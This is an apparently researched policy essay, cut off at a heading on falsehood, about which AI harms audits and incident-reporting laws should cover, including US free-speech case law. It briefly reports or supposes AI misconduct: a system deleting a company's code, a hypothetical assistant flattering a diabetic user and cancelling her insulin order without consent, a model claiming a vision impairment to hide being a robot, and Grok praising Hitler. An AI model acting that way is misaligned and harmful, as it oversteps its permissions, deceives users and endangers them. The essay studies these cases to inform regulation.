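# Which harms AI audits and mandatory incident reporting should cover

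## Audits, incident reports and how a law defines harm

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which can turn to almost any task, include chatbots and the software agents that companies build on the same models. They have already contributed to very different kinds of harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how fraudsters used them in a $25.6 million scam, trolls used them to make sexual images of real people, and one system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. For years the companies behind such systems tested them privately and chose what to tell outsiders, but governments have begun to limit that choice. According to the paper's 2026 conference version, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted requirements to report incidents with general-purpose AI by November 2025. On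 July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

Each of these laws has to define which harms it covers. A duty that applies only to harms as severe as mass casualties leaves out scams, faked images and deleted code. But if the law required reports of anything harmful, officials would receive more than they could read, and courts in the United States might strike the requirement down.

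### Who writes what, and when

A risk assessment is a company's own written study of the harms its system could cause, usually done before release, while the company can still change the product. In an audit, someone independent of the company checks a system or the company's safety practices against a stated standard. Auditors come back at intervals, and their findings go to the company, sometimes to a regulator, and sometimes in shortened form to the public. An incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, written afterward and sent to an authority or to the company.

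The Illinois statute, SB 315, contains all three. Under the definitions enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, it covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Before such a developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a transparency report and summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk, meaning roughly mass casualties or very large property damage. It must also send the state periodic summaries of the risks from models used only in-house, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The developer must be audited once a year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. After a "critical safety incident", as the statute defines it, the developer has 72 hours to inform the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, or 24 hours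 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Illinois Senate Democrats said when they advanced the bill that it also gives the public a way to report incidents.

Timing limits what each document can contain. A risk assessment can cover harms that nobody has yet suffered, but only those its writers thought of. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions, even if accurate at first, may mislead within days or weeks because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. It proposes that audit findings lapse when the assumptions behind them fail, and that a serious incident or a new release trigger a fresh review. Incident reports record harms that the other two missed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, argues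 for such reports on the grounds that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious outcome.

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, distinguish mandatory reports, which organisations must make by law, from voluntary reports, which individuals and groups usually send to an agency or professional body, and citizen reports, which come from the public, journalists and watchdogs. They leave out complaints to the company itself, which is a large omission. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. If AI users behave the same way, most of their reports of harm go to companies, and some developers had no channel for receiving them when Wei and Heim wrote.

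### What an auditor checks

An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, or whether what it did was good enough. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An auditor who confirms that a developer ran the tests in its published safety policy has verified compliance. The auditor has to examine outcomes to learn whether the model can help someone build a weapon, or whether the safeguards would stop that person.

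Illinois requires a compliance audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls it relatively modest because the auditor checks the developer against its own published framework and need not judge the model's capabilities or whether its safeguards are adequate. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees a bigger step because companies must now show that their processes work as intended, not just describe them. Cooley points to similar audit duties in two laws about online content, the EU's Digital Services Act and South Carolina's code for services that children use.

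Companies had made the same distinction in their voluntary commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published policies on criteria including external audit. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for promising yearly outside audits of compliance and expert advice on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic scored 75%. It promised a roughly annual outside review but confined it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI scored 50%, with a policy that had outsiders stress-test its safeguards but had nobody audit whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored 10% each. These policies change often. Since April 2026 Anthropic has authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request external review of the company's Risk Reports, which brings outside review closer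 to the substance.

There is a decent argument for auditing compliance first. Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois audit as premature because certified auditors, agreed methods and accepted safety standards did not yet exist. New York's legislators had passed a similar clause and then dropped it in negotiations. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the framework and audit duties begin only in 2028, and that checking a company against its own promises requires no settled science of AI safety. But it concedes that the design is weak where commitments are optional. Several developers' frameworks contain wording such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor cannot find a company to have breached. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of failing an audit by making fewer firm commitments.

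A compliance audit covers only the harms listed in the policy it checks. An Illinois framework concerns catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass every audit even if thousands of its users became dependent on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and what they call emergent social phenomena, such as addiction and the facilitation of self-harm. They also propose measuring a company against regulation and the industry's best practice as well as its own policies. The available standards do not yet support such audits for the social risks, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that any audit needs meaningful standards.

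### The parts of a reporting duty

A sentence such as "developers must report serious harm" leaves at least six questions open: which category of harm counts, how much harm there must be, how it must be connected to the AI system, whether it must already have happened, who decides, and who may read the result.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with the alternatives. The OECD's list of harms is broad and sets no minimum severity. By contrast,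 an earlier version of New York's law set a reporting threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

A legal definition that includes harm caused "indirectly" covers a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, which a company could otherwise attribute to the user's illness or family. The AI Incident Database, a public collection edited by volunteers, has a broader standard, requiring only that an AI system be "implicated" in an alleged harm.

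Definitions also differ on whether to count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD excludes them, and the EU's definition of a serious incident mostly does too. The AI Incident Database includes them, and California counts one kind of deception by a model even if nobody gets hurt. Wei and Heim put near misses third on a four-level scale. The first level is a hazard, a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm, such as a model's knowledge of how to write malicious software. The hazard becomes a situation once the developer releases the model to the public. If a user makes a political deepfake and social media platforms remove it before it spreads, that is a near miss. If criminals attack someone with a cyberweapon that the model wrote, that is a harm event. Testers can find hazards and situations in a laboratory, but near misses and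 harm events occur only in use, so a law that covers both groups needs reports from different people.

The company usually decides first whether an event must be reported, since it holds the logs and files the report. Vague rules therefore tend to favour the company. When American rules left unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the problem regulators had identified. Some states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this gap saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. Companies acting in good faith may also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative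 AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, and they doubt that companies can detect harm spread thinly over many users. Nobody has settled whether the same bad advice given to ten thousand people counts as one incident or ten thousand.

The last decision is whether to make reports public. Wei and Heim distinguish "reporting" to a body with oversight from "disclosure" to the public or to the people affected. Illinois exempts specified information under its act from the state's public-records law. Secrecy may encourage reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report errors if courts could not obtain the reports. But secrecy also withholds information from victims and researchers.

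### What other industries learned

Wei and Heim's main contribution is a comparison with fields that have collected incident reports for decades. They listed 22 safety-critical industries and kept nine with well-documented reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They used the literature on these nine to derive seven dimensions that anyone designing a reporting system must decide on.

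| Dimension | Options | Experience in the nine industries |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | One system seldom serves both, because fear of fines deters candid reporters |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Most systems do not take both safety and rights incidents |
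| Stage of the risk | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | By one estimate near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Mandates generally cover severe events, such as deaths and serious injuries |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous | Individuals fear reprisal; companies under a mandate usually report under their own names |
| What happens next | Sharing; disclosure; audit; regulatory action | In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates |

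The evidence for including near misses in mandatory reporting is fairly strong. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a rule limited to severe injuries would have excluded nearly all the reports the hospital could learn from. Mandatory reporting also has a better record than voluntary reporting of getting information from companies. Manufacturers file an estimated 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database because the law requires them to, and laws requiring firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average.

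Voluntary reporting has one celebrated success, the system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Aviation workers have sent it more than two million reports since 1975. NASA cannot punish airlines, and it removes names from the reports, which the regulator mostly may not use for enforcement. The railway regulator copied the arrangement, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that AI would resemble rail, because developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, and the industry has almost none of the labour unions that help run some aviation programmes. They did not weigh costs against benefits, so their comparison is more useful for deciding how to build a reporting system than whether to have one. They also leave largely open how to draft the definition of harm, since they list several approaches, such as lists of events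 or thresholds of damage, but do not find any of them clearly right for AI.

### Three sources of harm

An AI system can cause harm through the content of its output, such as an opinion, a falsehood or a recipe for a poison. Harm can also come from how its maker built the product to be used, including features and training choices that shape a person's habits, such as notifications, memory and flattery. Finally, the system can cause harm by taking actions that have effects outside the conversation, such as sending money or deleting files.

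A hypothetical case shows how easily different kinds of harm can mix. A woman with type 1 diabetes talks every evening to an assistant app. The app stores the private things she tells it and sends her a notification whenever she stays away for a day. Its maker trained the underlying model on users' positive ratings, so its replies tend to agree with her. One night she types that she is sick of insulin. The app praises her resolve and wrongly tells her that a strict diet can replace it. It also uses her linked pharmacy account to cancel her next delivery without asking, and a week later she is in hospital.

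A law on false health information would cover the reply, and investigators would need the transcript. A law on manipulative design would cover the notifications and the trained agreeableness, and they would need the maker's records of product tests and training. A law on autonomous action would cover the cancelled delivery, and they would need the log of commands to the pharmacy. A law on catastrophic risk would not require a report, because there was only one victim. If a law covered only injuries that a single listed cause "directly" led to, the maker could argue that the reply would have done no damage if the insulin had arrived, and that the cancellation would have done none if she had still wanted it.

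Researchers can tolerate such overlaps. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues think this variety may be useful, except in legal definitions, because a definition in a statute determines what someone must do. In the United States, it can also determine whether that duty is constitutional.

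### The American free-speech tests

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. It protects companies as well as people, and it limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a law requiring a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech. Lawyers call this compelled speech.

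Judges classify a speech rule by how it relates to the message. A ban on AI-written criticism of vaccines, but not praise, would be viewpoint-based because it favours one opinion. Viewpoint-based rules are the most suspect kind of content-based rule. A ban on everything AI systems write about vaccines would still be content-based, because someone has to read the text to know whether the rule applies. A ban on notifications after midnight is content-neutral if it applies whatever the notifications contain. A duty to disclose usually counts as content-based, because the government prescribes what the speaker must talk about.

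Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules by default. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve it, which it rarely can. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial or important interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the rule. Courts apply one form of it to content-neutral rules and another, the *Central Hudson* test, to commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a transaction, such as advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, the government's interest must be substantial, and the rule must directly advance it and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test is *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. It allows the government to compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", provided they reasonably relate to a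 substantial interest and do not unduly burden the speaker. Courts uphold most disclosure laws they review under this test.

How a court classifies a disclosure requirement often decides the case. A California law made social media companies report on how they moderate certain categories of content. A trial court allowed it under the more lenient *Zauderer* test, but in 2024 a federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny and blocked it. Judges disagree about how far commercial speech extends beyond advertising, and about whether a scientific dispute is enough to make a warning "controversial". Some would apply *Zauderer* to factual business disclosures generally, while a minority would limit it to correcting deceptive advertisements. As of June 2026, several of these questions were before the same appeals court in an appeal over California's law on disclosing AI training data.

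Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, tie the disclosure to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. This advice is harder to follow for a risk assessment, which is largely judgement, than for an incident report.

Three different reporting duties could each bring the diabetic woman's hospital admission to the same official's attention, but courts might review them differently. If the law required the maker to report replies that spread harmful health misinformation, the company would have to characterise speech as harmful, and a court could well apply strict scrutiny. The law could instead require the maker to report how many notifications the app had sent her that month and whether the model was trained on approval ratings. Those are facts about a product, so this duty has a fair claim to *Zauderer*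 review, though a judge who reads that case narrowly would apply *Central Hudson*. A duty to report the date and nature of any transaction the app carried out without her consent would probably be the easiest to defend.

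## Harmful viewpoints as a reporting category

A harmful viewpoint, as a reporting category, is an opinion in an AI system's output that lawmakers consider dangerous or unfair in itself. It usually means hateful, extremist or politically biased output. In July 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts on X. Its developer, xAI, deleted posts, apologised and blamed a software update that had been live for about 16 hours. A legislator who wants companies to report such events must define what was wrong with the posts, and the obvious terms, such as "hate" and "extremism", describe a point of view.

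Discrimination in decisions is a different harm from expressing a harmful viewpoint, such as a model writing that women make poor engineers. A hiring tool that ranks women's applications lower has kept people from getting jobs, and employment law applies even if the tool never produces an insulting word. An investigator can detect the ranking problem by comparing results for men and women, without deciding which opinions are hateful. The same training text can cause both problems, which is one reason people confuse them.

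### A report is the company's own speech

American lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. A reporting duty can violate the First Amendment either way, because people at the company write the report. Even if a court held that Grok's posts were nobody's protected speech, a law requiring xAI to report Grok's "hate speech" would make xAI state which posts were hateful, and xAI has its own right not to make that statement.

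The Supreme Court made such laws harder to defend in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. Although the notice was accurate, the Court refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test because abortion was anything but an "uncontroversial" topic. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how unevenly lower courts have applied this ruling. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones because it did not force shops into a political dispute. Courts later struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

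If a dispute among toxicologists is enough to make a disclosure controversial, a dispute about what counts as racism certainly is.

### *X Corp. v. Bonta*: the state's list of categories

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, applied to social media companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue. Twice a year, each company had to tell the state's attorney general whether its terms of service defined six categories of content: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference, and (by a later amendment) the distribution of controlled substances. It had to supply any definitions and describe any policies on those subjects. It also had to report how many posts it had flagged in each category, how many it had acted on, how often people had viewed them and how often users had appealed. Omitting or misstating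 something material could cost a company up to $15,000 per violation per day.

The law did not require a company to adopt any of the categories or remove any posts. The trial judge thought this made the law permissible, because a company only had to report policies it already had. X Corp., which owns X, appealed.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith, writing for a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, first considered whether the reports were commercial speech, since only commercial speech qualifies for the easier tests. The reports proposed no transaction. The Ninth Circuit had sometimes extended the category to sales pitches to individuals, contract negotiations and product warnings, all of which communicate the terms of a deal. Smith held that these reports went further, because they showed whether a company believed certain kinds of speech should be defined and banned. They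 were not advertisements, and the companies had no economic motive to write them.

California replied that the law was only a transparency measure. Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He reasoned that a platform's terms of service might be commercial speech, but its opinions about them were not. Those opinions include whether a post quoting slogans from a campus protest is hate speech, or whether a post about election fraud is misinformation. He also rejected the idea that a disclosure becomes commercial because customers might care about it. Customers might care about the political affiliations of a platform's managers, but the state could not use that interest to demand their disclosure under a lenient test.

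The reports therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that they could. Smith found them broader than necessary and mentioned two narrower options. A company could disclose whether it moderated certain categories without defining them, or hand over a sample of removed posts without explaining why it had removed them. Smith added in a footnote that the panel was not approving either option. The panel also did not decide whether California could require companies to submit their terms of service and describe how they enforce them, if the law named no categories of content. X's appeal did not challenge a separate requirement to post the terms publicly.

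This reasoning is weakest on existing policies. A company's published definition of hate speech is a historical fact that anyone can copy from its website, so it is odd to call the copy a new opinion. Smith hedged on this point, calling the law's limitation to existing policies "immaterial or at least non-dispositive". His stronger point is that the law made companies describe their practices in the state's terms. A platform with no rule on "radicalisation" had to tell the government so, under that heading, and could expect criticism for the gap. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, points to *Volokh v. James*, in which a court had also applied strict scrutiny to a New York law on editorial transparency.

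AB 587 also shows that a statistic can depend on a judgement. The panel blocked the statistics along with the definitions because the law sorted the statistics by the contested categories. Unlike a count of all posts removed last month, a count of hateful posts removed requires someone to decide first what is hateful.

### *NetChoice v. Bonta*: opinions about harm to children

Three weeks before the X ruling, the same three judges decided a case about risk assessments, which are closer to what AI laws require. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act covered online services that children were likely to use. Before offering a new service of this kind, a business had to write a report on eight questions, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", whether the service's algorithms could harm them, and whether it used features to keep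 them on it longer. The business then had to write a timed plan to reduce the risks before children gained access, and give the report to the attorney general on request.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) found that the law compelled speech, because it made businesses "opine on potential harm to children". He also found that it turned businesses into censors for the state, because a company that identified harmful content then had to plan how to keep children from it. He compared the law with a Dallas rule, at issue in a 1968 case, that made cinemas declare whether films were suitable for children.

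California said that the rule concerned data management and that a company could estimate children's exposure to harmful material without deciding what was harmful. The panel found such an estimate impossible, which is reasonable because a company can't measure exposure to something it hasn't defined. The panel applied strict scrutiny and suggested less restrictive means, such as encouraging voluntary content filters and teaching families to use them.

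In a passage that the think tank AEI quotes, the panel objected to measuring "the risk that children will be exposed to disfavored speech online", but it accepted that a duty to measure and disclose certain other risks might be unproblematic. The question about features that extend use did not mention content, yet it was blocked with the rest because every report also had to address harmful material. One badly chosen question can therefore lead a court to block a whole assessment. In a later ruling on other parts of the act, the Ninth Circuit noted that the block on these reports remained in place.

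### *xAI v. Bonta*: facts about training data

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law does not list any opinions for developers to report. xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in Los Angeles refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked that enforcement while the case continued.

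The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Bernal's reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. Before relying on a model for medical questions, for instance, someone might want to know whether it was trained on medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to root out bias and so influence its models' output. Bernal answered that the remark about biased data came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute suggested this aim. LawAI, the institute where Sokhansanj and Arnold work, likewise notes that the law requires no reporting on bias or on measures against it.

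Bernal ruled for California at this stage because xAI had not shown that it would probably win, though he did not apply the *Zauderer* test that California wanted. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, which would satisfy that test. But the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside rules on misleading advertising, so he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He thought it implausible that no consumer could use the summaries. He also warned that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally too weak an interest, that later evidence might show the summaries to be of little use, and that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end.

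On appeal, xAI has built on that caution. In its opening brief, it argues that consumer curiosity was the only interest California had put forward and that Bernal speculated about what the state might someday prove, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the disclosures "classic commercial speech" in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The court had not ruled by November 28. Meanwhile, the proceedings before Bernal are on hold, and developers must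 still publish their summaries.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports campaigners' concern that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine the safety disclosures that California, New York and Illinois require from the largest developers. Many of the people it quotes support California in the case, but even they think xAI is unlikely to win. Their more realistic worry is that if *Central Hudson* becomes the normal test, companies will have better grounds to sue over each new disclosure law and may delay several of them.

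### Where the line between facts and judgements falls

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit distinguished more sharply between reporting duties when it ruled on a challenge to two Californian laws by business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce. As Stempel (2026) reported in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, the court let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. It ruled against duties to report emissions by suppliers and customers and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk.

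Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) sets out the court's reasons. A company's own emissions were commercial information, and California had a substantial interest in giving investors accurate figures. Figures for suppliers' and customers' emissions concerned other people's conduct, so the court applied strict scrutiny, and it doubted that companies could get accurate numbers from estimates and industry averages. The climate-risk reports required predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and value judgements about how a business should respond. The court held that the reports went beyond economic information and forced companies to express subjective views on a politically contested subject, within a framework the state had written.

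| What California required | Test applied | Ruling on a temporary block |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and counts for hate speech, misinformation and similar categories | Strict scrutiny | Block granted |
| Reports on whether a service could expose children to harmful content | Strict scrutiny | Block upheld |
| Summary of AI training data | *Central Hudson* | Block refused; appeal pending |
| A company's own emissions and those from purchased energy | Intermediate scrutiny | Block refused |
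| Emissions by suppliers and customers | Strict scrutiny | Challengers likely to win |
| Climate-related financial risk | Strict scrutiny | Challengers likely to win |

These are all early rulings on who will probably win, not final decisions on whether a law is valid, but they show a fairly clear pattern. Companies have had to report what they themselves did or used, but courts have objected when a law required them to predict what might happen, report what other people did, or judge whether something was bad. The emissions ruling also makes a sweeping victory for xAI less likely, because a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit must normally follow the court's earlier published decisions.

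The line does not match the ordinary distinction between fact and opinion. The emissions of a company's suppliers are a matter of fact, but other companies produce them and they are hard to measure. The training-data summaries include some interpretation, since developers must explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest another reading of the cases, in which judges are more suspicious of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works. An incident report nearly always implies that something went wrong.

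### A chatbot that praises an extremist

Most of what an investigator would want to know about the Grok episode was factual. A law could require the company to report when the posts began and ended, how many people saw them, what they contained, which instructions or code the company had changed beforehand, and how it fixed the problem. xAI volunteered some of this in its apology, including how long the faulty code had been running. These are facts about a company's own product, much like facts about a factory's emissions.

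Other questions would conflict with the 2024 rulings. If the law required xAI to assess the risk that Grok would radicalise its users, the company would have to predict other people's beliefs and decide which ones are radical. If the law required it to report how many readers later joined an extremist movement, the company would be reporting on strangers' conduct with no reliable way to measure it.

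The hardest part to draft is the trigger, the sentence that determines when a company must report. Suppose the duty applies whenever a chatbot "praises a violent extremist". Even if the report could be a list of dates and numbers, the company would have to classify the output before it knew whether to file one. Praise of Nazi leaders is easy to classify. Praise of Nelson Mandela is harder, because he co-founded an armed organisation and the United States kept him on a terrorism watch list until 2008. A novelist may also ask for a fascist character's speech, or a student may ask why a dictator was popular, and the company would have to decide whether the response counts as praise. Each company would have to make these judgments and then formally endorse them in a government filing.

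A legislature could avoid naming specific opinions by requiring a report whenever a developer withdraws a public system, or urgently changes its instructions, because of what the system wrote. That would cover Grok's posts about Hitler, but also a chatbot that started answering in the wrong language, so officials would receive many reports about harmless faults. A company that saw nothing wrong with its chatbot's praise of Hitler would owe no report, because the rule would apply only when a developer acted to fix the problem.

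A regulator could also ask for a random sample of conversations, stripped of personal details, and judge them itself. This is close to Smith's suggestion about removed posts. The company would supply evidence without having to describe it. But the panel declined to approve even the social media version, and chatbot conversations are far more private than public posts.

### Why cover viewpoints at all, and whose standard to use

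A serious argument for including this category is that outsiders cannot see what a chatbot tells most of its users or why its answers change. They can only test it with their own questions. Newspaper readers all see the same editorial and can complain about it together, but chatbot users mostly read their answers alone, and a developer can change the hidden instructions for millions of them overnight. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which introduces the free-speech institute's brief in support of California, argues that a few large companies control the information about how these systems work and how they affect public debate. A system that praises mass murderers also raises concerns about violence.

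But much of this argument supports disclosing how a company steers its system more than it supports a state list of bad opinions. A rule requiring developers to publish their chatbots' standing instructions would have exposed a deliberate slant to the left or the right without any official having to say which one was harmful.

Defenders of the category can also reply that many developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and a law could require each one to report serious breaches of its own rules. The rules would be in the company's own words, so the state would not supply a definition of hate. This design avoids the strongest objection in the X case, that companies had to recast their practices in prescribed language, and it is close to what the panel left undecided. Smith also distinguished laws in Texas and Florida that required platforms to disclose moderation standards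 or high-level statistics without naming controversial topics. Other appeals courts had reviewed those duties under *Zauderer*, although the Supreme Court later set their judgments aside on other grounds.

A requirement that companies report breaches of their published rules, under their own headings, would have a fair chance of being upheld. Asking specifically for breaches of their rules on hate speech would impose the state's category again, and the Ninth Circuit has already held that limiting a report to existing policies does not save such a requirement. Even the first version requires a company to admit that a given answer broke a rule, which can be a matter of interpretation.

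Like a compliance audit, this design rewards a developer for publishing vaguer rules, or none. Figures from companies with different rules would not be comparable, and the stricter company would look worse. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to publish some rules, but if it specified which subjects the rules must cover, it would be repeating the approach of AB 587.

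### Colorado's law and demands for neutral AI

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required developers who learned that such a system had discriminated to notify the state's attorney general. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*, xAI filed a complaint against the act on April 9, 2026, its second challenge to state AI laws.

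A duty like Colorado's has better prospects than one about hateful output. If a lender's system refused black applicants twice as often as white applicants with the same finances, the report would describe measured refusal rates, and civil rights law already regulates lending decisions. Colorado's act was more open to challenge where it took a position on a politically contested question. Its definition of discrimination exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. An opponent could argue that the state treated unequal results differently depending on their purpose, and a developer who had to apply the exemption in a report would have to decide what counted as redress.

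Conservative officials have made demands that raise the same problem. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He called this possible consumer deception. But there is no neutral way to rank presidents on antisemitism, so a company could report a "biased" ranking only by accepting Bailey's view of the right one. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court wrote that it is not the government's job to correct the balance of private expression, a principle that protects companies from both Missouri and California.

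That same month President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The government has more freedom to set such conditions when it buys products than when it regulates them. The order still shows how difficult neutrality is to define, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it opposes. Its transparency provisions are more carefully drafted, since they let vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results, which are facts about the product. If Congress turned the order's definition of bias into a reporting duty for every developer, the law would probably fail for the reasons that defeated AB 587.

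### Confidential reports to a regulator

Keeping the reports secret may not avoid these problems. In the NetChoice case, California argued that its reports were exempt from the First Amendment because they remained confidential even after the attorney general received them. Smith answered that the state had cited no authority for such an exemption. He relied on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities privately give the attorney general the names of their major donors.

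Keeping reports private can still help a state defend a law once a court has chosen which legal test to apply. A private report exposes a company to less public pressure, and X Corp. had complained that publicity would push it to change its moderation policies. Private reporting also protects trade secrets. xAI argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. That objection mostly disappears if only a regulator reads the account.

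But secrecy weakens California's most successful argument, which is that disclosure informs customers and investors. Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because they inform people who are choosing a product, and the emissions disclosures survived partly because investors could use them. For a confidential report, the state would need another justification, most naturally that it needs the report to enforce a rule about conduct. Smith accepted that compelled speech raises less difficulty when it is "plainly incidental" to such a rule, and a regulator that may ban unsafe brakes can presumably ask about brake failures. But there is usually no such rule for harmful viewpoints, because the government cannot forbid a company to hold or publish most of the opinions it would be asking about.

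## Falsehood as a reporting category

Lawmakers have more existing law to draw on for falsehoods than for opinions, because some falsehoods are already illegal. Companies may not lie about their products, and people can sue over false accusations. But most false statements are legal in the United States, and a duty to report "false output" would cover those too. The phrase also combines four problems that require different evidence.

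A factual error is a wrong answer to a question that has a right answer. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) traces such errors to the fact that language models compose replies by predicting which words are likely to come next. When the training data has little on a subject, the model produces a statistical best guess that reads just like a true answer.

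A false statement about a person harms that person, who may lose a job or a customer because of it. For example, ChatGPT 3.5 produced the false statement that Lemley, a law professor who writes about trade secrets, was liable for misappropriating them.

A system deceives the user when it misrepresents what it is. In one test, a freelance worker asked a model whether it was a robot, and it answered that it had a vision impairment. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a teenager who killed himself in 2024, sued the chatbot company Character.AI. She alleged that the company had programmed its bots to pose as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025).

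Political misinformation often starts with a user who knows the claim is false. In January 2024, calls using an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary (Mei 2026, *The Disintegration of Free Speech*). The software did what its user wanted, so no test of its accuracy would have predicted the calls.

### Why most lies are legal
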